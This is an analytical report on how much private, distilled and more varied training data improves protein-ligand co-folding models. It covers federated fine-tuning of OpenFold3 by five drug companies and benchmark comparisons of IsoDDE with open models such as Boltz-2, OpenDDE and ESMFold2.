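Suppose an archive holds 200,000 structures but only 20,000 distinct kinds of binding. Let a = 780, b = 0.3 and c = 10, with error measured as the percentage of poses the model gets wrong. These values are invented, but they give a plausible starting error of 50%. A developer can add one of two datasets.

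| Addition | Distinct examples afterwards | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 50.0% |
| 10,000 structures, all new in kind | 30,000 | 45.4% |
| 1,000,000 structures, one in 1,000 new in kind | 21,000 | 49.4% |

The smaller dataset cuts the error by 4.6 points and the larger by 0.6, although the larger has 100 times as many structures. The two would be equally useful if one in 100 of the larger dataset's million structures were of a new kind. So a company offered data would want to know the share of new examples at least as much as the total.

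Near-duplicates are still useful if they resemble the cases a user cares about. Chemists usually improve a drug by making dozens of variants of one molecule, all of which bind the same pocket. For that project, another 50 structures of the same protein with similar ligands could be more useful than 50 from across biology. Škrinjar and colleagues make the same point about series of related molecules, and warn that a small chemical change can alter the pose in a way current models miss.

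Their results also include some direct evidence that variety helps. The models did better on ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, even when the pocket and pose were unfamiliar. Most of these ligands were analogues of natural molecules such as ATP, which bind many unrelated proteins, so the training data included them in many settings.

Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on unfamiliar complexes. The extra entries mostly turned unfamiliar test cases into familiar ones. However, a gain would have been hard to detect, because the additions enlarged a training set of about 180,000 experimental structures by only about 14%. On the invented curve above, 14% more distinct examples would cut the error by 1.5 points. Boltz-2 also produced predictions for fewer than 900 test complexes, with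 few in the lowest bins. The result suggests that ordinary growth of the PDB will not solve the problem soon, but it is much weaker evidence about what a large and deliberately varied dataset would do.

### Twenty-two million cells

Models of single cells learn from a different kind of data, measurements of which genes are active in each cell. Public collections of this data are huge. Developers usually pretrain a model on it, which means training the model on a general exercise, such as guessing hidden genes, before using it for a particular task, such as identifying a cell's type.

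DenAdel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, tested whether pretraining on more cells improves such models. Using a collection of 22.2 million cells, they pretrained 400 models and ran 6,400 experiments. Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the size of current training sets, some of which exceed 100 million cells. They found no clear data scaling law like the one for large language models.

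*Biotech's AI Revolution Will Be Won in the Lab* (2026), a post from the drug-discovery company Peptone, reports that most of the models stopped improving at about 1% of the collection, or roughly 200,000 cells, and that simple statistical methods often matched the large models. Peptone has a reason to favour this result, because its business depends on producing its own specialised data.

Redundancy probably explains part of the plateau. Healthy liver cells from the same person have much the same genes switched on, so a model learns very little from the ten-thousandth. But redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because Peptone also reports in its post that it did not help to add more varied data or cells in which researchers had deliberately disrupted genes.

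The pretraining exercise may be the bigger problem, because getting better at guessing hidden genes need not make a model better at identifying cell types. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (2026), Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues assembled data from 104 million human cells to train a newer version of Geneformer, one of the best-known single-cell models. Given equal amounts of data, training on this newer, more varied collection gave a lower error at guessing hidden genes than training on the 2021 collection. Newer experiments also detect more genes per cell, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the data on the pretraining exercise, whereas DenAdel and colleagues looked at tasks that biologists care about, so both results could be right.

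*scTab*, by Fischer, Fischer and colleagues, describes a model trained directly to identify cell types. It was also trained on 22.2 million cells, and it did improve with more data. Extra data that doesn't help one kind of training can evidently help another.

The tests may also be causing the plateau. *Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* reports that leading models now score above 85–95% on standard tests of cell type. When nearly every model scores this high, the test can no longer show which is better. This is a fair objection to the cell-type results, but it would not explain a plateau on tasks where scores are still low.

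Co-folding models have much more room to improve. They fail on most complexes in the lowest bin, and conventional docking shows that physics-based methods can find the right answers. The single-cell results are therefore a poor guide to how much a co-folding model would gain from new structures, but they are a good reason to test a sample of a dataset before paying for all of it.

### How far predicted structures can go

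Distillation sets are a cheap way to enlarge a training set, and developers have used them at large scale. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-folding model from ByteDance with 26.5 million training structures, 147 times the number of experimental ones. About 3.3 million came from the AlphaFold database. The team predicted another 23 million from MGnify sequences using AlphaFold2's weights, much as OpenFold did.

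These predictions add coverage, since only about 2 million of the 23 million resembled anything in the groups of proteins the team had built from the AlphaFold database. They also pass on part of the design of the teacher model, AlphaFold2, which has rules of 3D geometry built in and so treats a protein the same way whichever direction it faces. Models in the style of AlphaFold 3 have to learn this from examples, so they need more of them.

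Zhou and colleagues tested how much AlphaFold2's predicted structures mattered by continuing to train a partly trained model with and without them. Without them, the model's accuracy on single protein chains dropped immediately. Its accuracy in predicting how molecules fit together changed less, at least in the short term, as one would expect, because every predicted structure in the set was a single protein chain. AlphaFold2 cannot place ligands, so its predictions contain no ligand poses to learn from.

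The finished models show a similar pattern. On FoldBench, a test of 1,522 recent structures, the two versions of SeedFold placed 63.1% and 66.5% of ligands correctly, compared with 64.9% for AlphaFold 3. The test has only 558 protein-ligand cases, so these differences could be due to chance. On antibodies, the better version of SeedFold scored 53.2% and AlphaFold 3 scored 47.9%. But SeedFold is larger than most of its rivals, and AlphaFold 3 also had its own distillation set, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the data.

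Zhou and colleagues did not train versions with different numbers of predicted structures, which would have shown where the gains stop. Their training schedule suggests that they had more predicted structures than they needed. It ran for 100,000 steps of 256 examples each, or 25.6 million examples, half of them experimental. The model therefore trained on each PDB structure about 70 times on average, and on at most half of the predicted ones. This makes OpenFold's choice of a smaller set than Livermore's look sensible.

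A developer could try to fill the gap in ligand data by training a new model on the predictions of an existing co-folding model. But the existing model is least reliable on unfamiliar complexes, which are the ones where more data is needed. Filtering the predictions by the model's confidence, as the first OpenFold did, works poorly for ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues tested confidence scores on equal numbers of right and wrong poses. Boltz-1's score sorted 70–90% of them correctly, depending on the bin, and the scores of the other three models stayed below 75%.

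Suppose a teacher model gets 20% of unfamiliar poses right, and its confidence score correctly classifies 75% of the right poses and 75% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 predictions, 200 are right, and 150 of those pass the filter. The other 800 are wrong, and 200 of them also pass. The student would then train on 350 poses, most of them wrong. Many of the errors would probably be copies of poses already in the PDB, so the student would learn to repeat them with more confidence. A stricter filter would let through fewer errors, but also fewer of the unusual poses that make the extra data useful.

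Physics-based methods might supply poses that a model trained on the PDB could not. Docking software did well on unfamiliar complexes when Škrinjar and colleagues gave it the correct protein shape, but the shape a protein takes around a ligand usually comes from the same experiment that reveals the pose. When they used AlphaFold 3's predicted shapes instead, docking also got worse as the complexes became less familiar. For now, the surest source of new poses is measurement, including the private structures that five drug companies have used to improve OpenFold3.

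## What five drug companies' private structures added to OpenFold3

Five drug companies have run the most direct test so far of what private structures add to a co-folding model. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly fine-tuned the second preview of OpenFold3 on 20,167 of their own structures of proteins with small molecules (ligands) bound to them. They then tested it on 1,056 held-out private structures. The share of ligands in the right pose rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*. Apheris, the Berlin company whose software the five used, calls the new model AISB-1-Fed, after the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, to which all five drug companies belong.

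*Nature* covered the result on 14 September 2026. The rival models' scores and most details of the controls come from NetEase's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese article on private data in drug discovery that draws on *Nature*'s story. The NetEase article contains small errors, such as calling Apheris French, but its figures match Apheris's wherever both give them.

The companies wanted to make up for the shortage of druglike molecules in the PDB. John Karanicolas, AbbVie's head of computational drug discovery, told *Nature* in 2025 that the archive lacks "exactly the data that's present in our internal data", as quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. About 10,600 PDB structures contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. That is around 4% of the archive, but Apheris' chief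 executive gave a share of druglike structures half that size in 2025, so both figures are approximate.

Apheris says the private structures roughly tripled the drug-relevant data available for training. This is probably an overestimate, because Apheris seems to count every private structure as drug-relevant but applies a stricter standard to the PDB. Most molecules in a drug project are early attempts that never reach a patient, and Apheris leaves such molecules out of its PDB count.

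### How rivals can train one model together

A crystal structure from a drug project reveals which protein a company is pursuing and which molecules it is trying, so rivals don't normally show each other theirs. Federated learning lets them train a shared model anyway. Each company keeps its structures on its own computers, and only the model's weights travel. One round has four steps:

1. A central server sends every company the same copy of the weights.
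2. Each company trains its copy on its own structures for a short time.
3. Each company sends its changed weights back.
4. The server averages the five versions, weight by weight, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round.

The usual averaging rule is:

w = Σ(n_k/n)·w_k

Here w_k is the value company k reached for a particular weight, n_k is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total for all the companies. Suppose one company has 6,000 structures and another has 2,000, and a weight ends the round at 0.30 in the first company's copy and 0.50 in the second's. The shared value is then 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.35. A simple average, which gives every company the same influence, would be 0.40. The usual rule gives every structure the same influence, so the company with the most structures affects the result most.

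The five companies' contributions probably had equal weight. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, an account of the project's engineering, gives no formula, but it explains that the companies trained in step mainly so that each would contribute equally. Each company had the same number of GPUs and took the same number of training steps per round, so if n_k is the number of examples a company processed in that round, the usual rule gives nearly the same result as a simple average. The choice between them would matter more in a network with one very large member.

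Federated learning could give the same result as pooling the data if every company took just one training step before averaging. In the simplest form of training, a step moves the weights w against the gradient g_k, the direction that most increases the error on company k's data. With a step size of η, company k's new weights are w − η·g_k. Averaging these gives w − η·Σ(n_k/n)·g_k, which is what one computer holding all the structures would get after one step.

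In practice, the companies could not average that often, because each update was about 2 GB and had to pass through a slow, tightly controlled connection. They averaged every ten steps instead. Between averages, each copy drifted towards its own company's data, so the combined model was not quite what pooling the data would have produced. Apheris had tested simple averaging on Boltz-1 and OpenFold3 beforehand, along with DiLoCo, a newer method designed for less frequent averaging.

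Training in step also meant that every company had to wait for the slowest one. Apheris gives the example of four companies that finish a round in two minutes and a fifth that takes 24 seconds longer, which wastes 40 minutes over 100 rounds. In early runs, some companies' connections were much slower than others', and engineers from several organisations had to find the bottleneck. During testing, Apheris found a bug in the open-source software its own software was built on, which slowly used up the central server's memory until the run crashed.

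The computing was fairly cheap. Each company used 16 high-end GPUs, or 80 in all, for close to a month. This came to about 58,000 GPU hours, two thirds of what OpenFold3's final training run took. At $2.50 an hour, it would cost around $144,000, or $29,000 per company. Apheris published these figures months before the September results, so the companies' final run may have differed somewhat. Even at several times that price, the computing would be a minor expense for a drug company, but other groups don't have the companies' structures.

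### Preparing the data and scoring the predictions

NetEase said that making the five datasets consistent was the hardest part of the training. The companies used different file formats, naming rules and annotations, and none of them could inspect another's files to see why something had failed. They agreed on a common format and quality thresholds, then each checked its own structures locally. A fix for one company's formatting problem could often help the others.

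The companies also had to keep test examples from leaking into the training data. Drug companies often pursue the same proteins. If one had trained on its structures of KRAS, the cancer protein that sotorasib binds, and another had put its own KRAS structures in the test set, the test would have been too easy. Because their target lists are confidential, the companies agreed on a standard for splitting the data without seeing each other's lists, and each chose test projects that were unlikely to appear in another company's training set.

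The first of the two accuracy measures, PL-lDDT, covers the interface between protein and ligand. In the standard version of this score, the evaluator lists the distances between each ligand atom and the protein atoms near it in the measured structure, then calculates the fraction that the prediction reproduces at each of four tolerances, from 0.5 to 4 ångströms. The score is the average of the four fractions. A perfect prediction scores 1, and in this test a prediction passed at 0.8.

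The second measure, bisyRMSD, concerns the pose. The evaluator lays the predicted pocket over the measured one and finds how far each of the ligand's N atoms is from its true position. If d is that distance, the score is:

RMSD = √(Σd²/N)

The calculation allows for symmetry, so a ring that has flipped onto itself doesn't count as an error. A prediction passed if the result was 2 ångströms or less.

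The two measures can give conflicting results. Because the RMSD squares the distances, a few badly placed atoms can dominate it. If 18 of a ligand's 20 atoms are 0.5 ångströms out and the other two are 8 ångströms out, the RMSD is 2.6 and the prediction fails, even though most contacts with the protein are about right. The interface score is also less affected when the protein differs slightly in shape from the measured one, according to *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking*. In Runs N' Poses, Škrinjar and colleagues required predictions to score well on both measures, while the five companies reported them separately.

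### The gains

| Model | Interfaces that passed | Poses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 (second preview) | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | About 40.9% | About 36.5% |
| AISB-1-Fed | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Fine-tuning raised OpenFold3's success rate by 16.5 percentage points on interfaces and 17.9 on poses. Out of 1,056, the model got about 170 more interfaces and 190 more poses right, and its failures on each measure fell by about a quarter. AISB-1-Fed beat Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the test, by 11.2 points on interfaces and 10.3 on poses. Apheris gives the lead on poses as 11 points in one place and 10 in another, and 10 is correct.

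These differences are too large to attribute to chance if the test structures are independent of each other. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n structures is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.5 points here. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±4 points. The true margin could be a little smaller because all the models were tested on the same structures, including the same hard cases.

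The margin of error could also be much larger, because structures from one drug project resemble each other. In the extreme case where each project supplied ten test structures and a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the test would amount to about 106 independent cases, with a margin of around 13 points. The gains over the original OpenFold3 would still hold, but the lead over Boltz-2 could be due to chance. Real projects are less uniform, so the lead is probably real, though less certain than a test of 1,056 structures might suggest.

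OpenFold3 and AISB-1-Fed were each scored on the pose the model ranked highest. OpenFold3 is known to rank its poses poorly, so some of the improvement may come from better ranking. Better ranking would be just as useful to a chemist, but it would mean the model had learned less about how new molecules bind than an 18-point gain implies.

Even after fine-tuning, AISB-1-Fed put more than half of the ligands in the wrong place, which is far from the network's long-term goal of precision close to that of X-ray crystallography. Public co-folding models place more than 75% of ligands correctly on popular public benchmarks, but Boltz-2's success rate on the companies' structures was less than half that. This fits the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar complexes in Runs N' Poses.

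The fine-tuned model also got better at predicting how proteins fit together, which the companies had not trained it to do. It predicted the interface between proteins well in 62.6% of 443 complexes with several protein chains, compared with around 40% for the public models. This is most likely because many of the private crystals contain more than one chain, which gave the model plenty of new examples. Two copies of a protein tend to pack together in the same way whatever drug is bound, so their interface is easier to learn than the ligand's pose. The result may be weak evidence of how well the model handles harder cases, such as antibodies binding their targets.

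### Private data or just more data

OpenFold3's own experimental structures stop at September 2021, so a fine-tuned version could improve simply by catching up with the PDB. To test this, the team trained a control from the same weights, using only public structures up to 19 November 2025. Boltz-2 was already in use the month before that date, so the control had newer public data than Boltz-2, although NetEase says the team chose the date to match Boltz-2 and other models. Even with this newer data, the control did clearly worse than AISB-1-Fed, which is strong evidence that the private structures caused much of the gain. We would need the control's exact scores to say how much, because some of the 17.9 points must be due to newer public data if AISB-1-Fed used it too.

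The team also fine-tuned separate versions of OpenFold3, each on one company's structures. AISB-1-Fed, which was trained jointly on all five companies' structures, beat every one of them at predicting structures from the five companies.

This is weaker evidence that a company gains by joining. A model tuned on Takeda's structures has an advantage on Takeda's part of the test but none on the other four parts, whereas the shared model was trained on data from every company. The shared model could therefore score higher on the combined test without beating Takeda's own model on Takeda's projects. To judge the benefit, each company needs to compare the shared model with its own on its own held-out structures. Apheris designed the project so that the companies could run this comparison privately, and three of the five have joined a second project, which suggests that they liked what they found.

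Narrow fine-tuning can work. In the DiffDock-L study, researchers fine-tuned an older docking model to predict how drugs bind kinases, a family of enzymes that includes CDK2 and MEK1. The fine-tuned versions beat Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 on one class of drugs, which bind next to the ATP pocket rather than in it. The test set was small, but the result shows that a modest amount of well-chosen data can greatly improve a model on a narrow task.

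Gabriele Corso, chief executive of the company behind the competing model Boltz-2, said his team had also seen clear improvements when it fine-tuned models on private data with drug companies. Boltz-2 started 7.6 points ahead of OpenFold3 on poses in the five companies' test, so fine-tuning it on the same structures might have produced an even better model. Or the two models might have ended up about level, if the private data mostly gave OpenFold3 abilities that Boltz-2 already had.

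### Whether the weights reveal the structures

A model's weights can retain traces of its training data, so private structures can leak through the model even if the data stays in place. The team tried two kinds of attack on AISB-1-Fed. In a reconstruction attack, someone tries to recover the training structures from the model. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a structure tries to tell whether it was in the training set, for instance by checking whether the model is unusually accurate on it. Neither attack revealed a leak that an outsider could exploit.

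The researchers added that membership inference would be of little use anyway, since the attacker would first need the full experimental structure of the molecule bound to its protein. This is more reassuring about outsiders, who rarely have such structures, than about the other members, who hold the complete weights and work on many of the same targets. A company that had independently made a similar molecule and solved its structure might benefit from knowing that a rival had done the same.

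Apheris says its tests confirm that trained models don't leak sensitive information, but such tests can only show that particular attacks failed. The five companies' security teams evidently found the risk acceptable, and they had more to lose from a mistake than Apheris did.

### What the test leaves open

All the test structures came from the five companies that supplied the training data. The test projects were new, but they probably resembled the training projects in other ways. For example, a company's chemists tend to reuse favourite molecular fragments, and its crystallographers tend to prepare proteins in similar ways. AISB-1-Fed may therefore have learned more about these five companies' work than about binding in general. That would hardly matter to the companies, which plan to use the model on their own projects, but it would make it much harder to judge from these tests how well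 the model would work for others.

A public benchmark would help to separate the two, but the team has not run one. NetEase's description of the control implies that AISB-1-Fed also trained on public structures up to November 2025. If so, its training data would include the complexes in Runs N' Poses, and that benchmark would no longer be a fair test. A fair public test would need newer structures, which should not be hard to find at the rate the PDB is growing.

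The team also did not compare AISB-1-Fed with the newest systems, and it presumably left out AlphaFold 3 too, because of its licence terms. AISB-1-Fed did beat "every public model tested", but that does not make it the best co-folding model available. It could be well ahead of the best closed systems or well behind them.

Apheris has a strong commercial interest in the result. In October 2026 it expanded its federated-learning software with Foundry, which lets companies evaluate models and fine-tune them on their own data. Apheris said at the launch that members of its networks can use Foundry to customise the models they trained together. The company therefore profits both when drug firms pool their data and when they adapt the pooled model. The large gain over the control is hard to dismiss as marketing, but people who wanted the project to succeed chose the tests.

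### An open base for a members-only model

AISB-1-Fed belongs to the companies that made it. The AISB Network's nine members choose which projects to join, and only those who take part in a project receive its model and own its weights under their contract. Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim belonged to the network in 2025 but did not contribute structures to this project, so under these rules they would not get the model. *Nature* reported in 2025 that there were no plans to release it outside the member companies. This excludes academics, even though AlQuraishi's lab at Columbia helped adapt OpenFold3 for the project.

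OpenFold3's licence, Apache 2.0, allows this because it lets anyone change the model and keep the result private. Some software licences require people who distribute a modified version to share its source on the same terms, but such a rule would probably not have made the companies' version public. It usually applies only when someone passes the software on, and the companies would then have to share the source with the recipients, who are all members already.

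When Apheris joined the OpenFold Consortium, the announcement on Business Wire described a division of labour in which OpenFold would supply open base models and initiatives such as the AISB Network would extend them with private data. The drug companies that fund OpenFold also have a reason to want the base models to stay open. They "really did not want to be dependent on Google", according to Understanding AI, and a public model they can all modify gives them an alternative.

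The public gets some benefit from this work. Apheris sent its fix for the memory bug to the relevant open-source project, and it is now public knowledge that about 20,000 well-chosen structures can make a large difference. But the improved weights and the structures themselves remain private.

Isomorphic Labs had the commercial rights to AlphaFold 3 to itself, and capability has now spread to five more companies, which have a strong model that they own and can change. The open release of OpenFold3 made this easier. But the gap between these five companies and everyone else has grown. A university lab or small biotech firm can download OpenFold3 and legally do everything the five did, though it has no private structures to train on. On the kind of problem the five companies work on, it would be about 10 points behind them on poses with the best public model and 18 points behind with OpenFold3.

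More private data could widen the gap further. Drug companies hold more private structures than the entire PDB, according to industry estimates reported by NetEase. If so, the 20,167 structures in this project are less than a tenth of the industry's private total.

Membership terms can be less strict. In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, a federated platform with 18 models that it had trained on data Lilly says is worth a billion dollars. Small biotech firms that qualify can use the models for free in exchange for contributing data. This gives access to firms that could not join the AISB Network as equal partners, though Lilly decides who qualifies.

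### MELLODDY and AISB Bind

The drug industry had already used federated learning in MELLODY, a European public-private project that ran from 2019 to 2022 and brought together ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. According to NVIDIA, the project had 17 partners in total, including universities and technology firms. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes the project's platform as the first to train a shared drug-discovery model on this scale without exposing the partners' data.

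MELLODDY showed that rivals could work this way, but people in the industry generally thought its improvements in accuracy were small. Its model was a fairly simple neural network that predicted a molecule's biological activity from its "fingerprint", a list of the chemical fragments it contains, and did not use the 3D structure of the target protein. NetEase credits the better result in 2026 to a stronger base model, more mature software and improved federated methods.

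The type of data may matter just as much. Atomic positions are comparable across companies once the file formats agree, but a molecule's measured activity depends on the experiment, so two companies can get different numbers for the same molecule and protein. That makes activity results harder to combine, and a shared model gains less from combining them. OpenFold3 also had a lot of room to improve, since it started with fewer than a third of its poses right. The two projects measured such different things that we can learn little about federated learning itself by comparing them.

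A second AISB project will test this explanation. In AISB Bind, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson will train a model to predict how tightly small molecules bind their targets. Companies could use it to search large libraries for promising molecules and to choose which variant of a molecule to make next. The work is still in progress as of December 2026. Of the four companies, only AstraZeneca is new. Astex and Takeda took part in the first project but not this one.

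The four companies are contributing structures, precise measurements of binding and potency, and results from high-throughput screening, in which robots quickly test very large numbers of molecules against a protein. Most molecules in a typical screen do nothing, so screening data could supply the examples of failed binding that the PDB lacks. But the results are noisy and depend heavily on how each company ran its experiments. AISB Bind combines the kind of model that worked in the first project with much the same kind of data that produced only modest gains in MELLODDY.

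In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Engkvist suggests that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it than to build more complex federated systems. Engkvist's company has joined a project to create open data on how proteins interact with small molecules.

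## How open models compare with closed commercial systems

The five drug companies did not test their model against closed systems. The strongest of these is probably IsoDDE, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, announced on 10 February 2026. Outsiders cannot run IsoDDE, so every comparison between it and an open model relies on Isomorphic's own published scores.

### What Isomorphic reported

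Isomorphic Labs' 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), presents results on four tasks: placing a ligand in a protein, placing an antibody on its target, predicting how tightly a molecule binds, and finding pockets where a drug might fit.

IsoDDE's results on unfamiliar molecules impressed outside scientists most. In the Runs N' Poses bin least similar to the training data, IsoDDE placed 50% of ligands correctly and AlphaFold 3 placed 23.3%, according to *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. The bin is small, but if Isomorphic tested on about 80 complexes, as other groups have, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 points, so the 27-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Boltz-2 would be a poor comparison in this bin because its training data is newer.

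In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) gave the example of a molecule bound to the immune protein NKG2D. The pocket is hidden until the molecule binds, so a model cannot find it from the structure of the unbound protein. IsoDDE predicted the bound structure correctly and AlphaFold 3 did not.

The report does compare IsoDDE with Boltz-2 on predicting antibody complexes. Researchers usually grade these predictions with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted interface matches the measured one. Scores of at least 0.23 are acceptable, and scores above 0.8 are high quality. On 334 complexes unlike the training data, 39% of IsoDDE's predictions were high quality, compared with 17% of AlphaFold 3's and 2% of Boltz-2's. With 1,000 attempts per complex, IsoDDE reached 59%.

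Predictions of binding strength are usually scored by the correlation r between predicted and measured values, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The standard method, free-energy perturbation, is a slow physics simulation that needs a crystal structure to start from. IsoDDE does not need one, and it scored 0.85 against the simulation's 0.78 on one public benchmark. On another, they roughly tied, at 0.73 and 0.72. In CASP16, a blind contest held in 2024, IsoDDE would have scored 0.75 and the next best method 0.65. Tamarind Bio gives Boltz-2's score on the same contest as 0.65, so Boltz-2 was presumably the next best. IsoDDE's predictions account for 56% of the variation in binding strength there and Boltz-2's for 42%, calculated by squaring the correlations.

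On the fourth task, Isomorphic compared IsoDDE with P2Rank, a widely used open-source pocket finder, rather than with an open co-folding model. On a measure where 1 is perfect, IsoDDE scored 0.75 and P2Rank 0.51, but on hidden pockets the scores were only 0.17 and 0.10. Using only the protein's sequence, IsoDDE also found a hidden pocket on cereblon, which the drug thalidomide binds. Experimenters had discovered that pocket only recently, after about 15 years in which researchers knew of one main way to drug the protein.

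### What Isomorphic withheld

The report gives a cut-off date for the training data but doesn't describe the data's contents. It also omits most details of the model's design and training. According to Endpoints News, it isn't clear which models make up the engine.

These omissions matter most for binding strength. Pat Walters, who had earlier examined how the commercial model Pearl handled unfamiliar complexes, told Endpoints that test data can easily leak into the training of such models, and that Isomorphic had not described how it prevented this. Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, said the comparison with physics simulations lacked the detail needed to interpret it. Farid has a commercial interest in that comparison because Schrödinger sells those simulations, but Walters' objection is separate from his.

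*STORM* (2026), a paper on a rival method for predicting binding strength, leaves IsoDDE out of its comparisons because a better score may only reflect different training data. It also leaves out AQAffinity, SandboxAQ's model built on OpenFold3, because AQAffinity's training data overlaps with the tests. That overlap was found because SandboxAQ had disclosed its data. If IsoDDE had the same problem, outsiders could not find it.

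The result on unfamiliar ligands has a similar weakness. Runs N' Poses compares complexes only with the public PDB, so a complex could count as unfamiliar and still closely resemble a private structure that Isomorphic had licensed. A cut-off date would not rule this out, since a company can hold a structure for years before it publishes anything similar.

Independent testing would settle some of these doubts. In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, amorehead pointed out that outside researchers would only need a way to submit proteins and get predictions back, not the model's weights. AlphaFold 3 was available this way from its first day.

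### The open models of late 2026

Boltz-2 and ByteDance's Protenix are two of the four open model families that matter most for the comparison. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, predicts binding strength as well as structure. Tamarind Bio puts it slightly behind AlphaFold 3 on structures, and *STORM*, published in November 2026, describes it as the most widely deployed co-folding model that predicts binding strength. Protenix closely follows AlphaFold 3's method. Its first full version came out in February 2026 and its second in April.

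Biohub, the research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2 in May 2026. It builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, so it can predict a structure with or without an alignment of related protein sequences. Biohub (2026) reported that the model beat AlphaFold 3 on complexes of several proteins, including antibodies. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Sergey Ovchinnikov, a computational biologist at MIT, called the results impressive but not very surprising, given what Isomorphic and some open models had already achieved.

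OpenDDE, named in response to Isomorphic's IsoDDE, is the most ambitious of the four. A team at Aureka AI Research released it in July 2026 and described it in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They report "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy" in the abstract. The code and weights have the same permissive licence as OpenFold3's, but the release is a preview that its developers do not yet recommend for production use (OpenDDE, 2026).

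OpenDDE is also an early sign that OpenFold's training data is useful to others. Hua and colleagues trained it partly on predicted structures that OpenFold released, which made up about 35% of the examples in the longest training stage. They mention no tie to the OpenFold Consortium beyond thanking it and others for code and data.

### Results on shared tests

The most useful independent comparison comes from *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, by researchers at KAIST in South Korea. In September 2026 they ran AlphaFold 3 and three open models on the same targets with the same alignments. They scored the highest-confidence attempt of each model's 25. The last two rows of the table come from Isomorphic's report.

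| Model | Unfamiliar ligands (Runs N' Poses) | Ligands (FoldBench) | Antibodies (FoldBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (KAIST) | 28.9% | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Protenix-v1 (KAIST) | 21.1% | 62.7% | 47.6% |
| ESMFold2 (KAIST) | 27.8% | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenDDE (KAIST) | 15.6% | 55.3% | 59.4% |
| AlphaFold 3 (Isomorphic) | 23.3% | 64.9% | 47.9% |
| IsoDDE (Isomorphic) | 50% | 76.0% | 75.6% |

AlphaFold 3's scores differ by up to six points between the two sources because the groups set up the tests differently and dropped different targets. Comparing each model's lead over AlphaFold 3 within the same source is therefore safer. On unfamiliar ligands, IsoDDE scores 27 points above AlphaFold 3, while the best open model, ESMFold2, scores one point below AlphaFold 3. On FoldBench's ligands, IsoDDE beats AlphaFold 3 by 11 points and ESMFold2 beats it by 3. On antibodies, IsoDDE beats it by 28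 points and OpenDDE beats it by 7.

Open models have therefore roughly caught up with AlphaFold 3 but are still well behind IsoDDE's reported scores, especially on unfamiliar ligands. The claim that OpenDDE matches IsoDDE is too broad. The model came last on both ligand tests, and its developers say in the body of the paper that they focused on how proteins fit together and did not optimise it for ligands.

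The claim is more plausible for antibodies, but it depends on whose figures one uses. OpenDDE got 59.4% of FoldBench's antibodies right in KAIST's test and 70.0% in its developers' own. In Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, it got 76.1%, half a point above IsoDDE. Tamarind earns money by hosting these models, and it compared them with AlphaFold 3's published score instead of rerunning the model. On its second benchmark, chosen to keep recent structures out of the training data, AlphaFold 3 scored 60.9% and an antibody-focused version of OpenDDE scored 68.2%. That lead of about 7 points is close to the one KAIST found.

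A third test also favoured OpenDDE. On recent antibody complexes that OpenDDE's developers had collected, KAIST found that OpenDDE predicted 58.9% acceptably and AlphaFold 3 predicted 47.7%. OpenDDE is very likely better than AlphaFold 3 at antibodies, but the only evidence that it equals IsoDDE is one favourable test by a company that sells access to OpenDDE.

Part of the remaining difficulty with antibodies is choosing among predictions. OpenDDE's developers found that with hundreds of attempts per target, more than 90% of FoldBench's antibodies had at least one acceptable prediction. But the share of high-quality answers among the model's top-ranked predictions rose only from about 28% to 34% with the extra attempts. IsoDDE gained 20 points from extra attempts on its own test set, so it may be much better at selecting its good predictions.

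### Data, methods or computing

In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, attributed IsoDDE's accuracy to "a combination of compute, data [and] algorithms" and said the company would not reveal the recipe. Open developers could buy more computing and could in time rediscover the algorithms, but they would need new measurements to make up for private structural data.

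**Private data.** Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, noted that the report followed "extensive efforts" by Isomorphic to access drug companies' structures, so outsiders could not tell how much the extra data had helped. Michael Schaarschmidt, Isomorphic's director of machine learning, said the company used public data, synthetic data and sources that it tries to license. Private structures can produce gains of this size, as the five companies' fine-tuned model showed.

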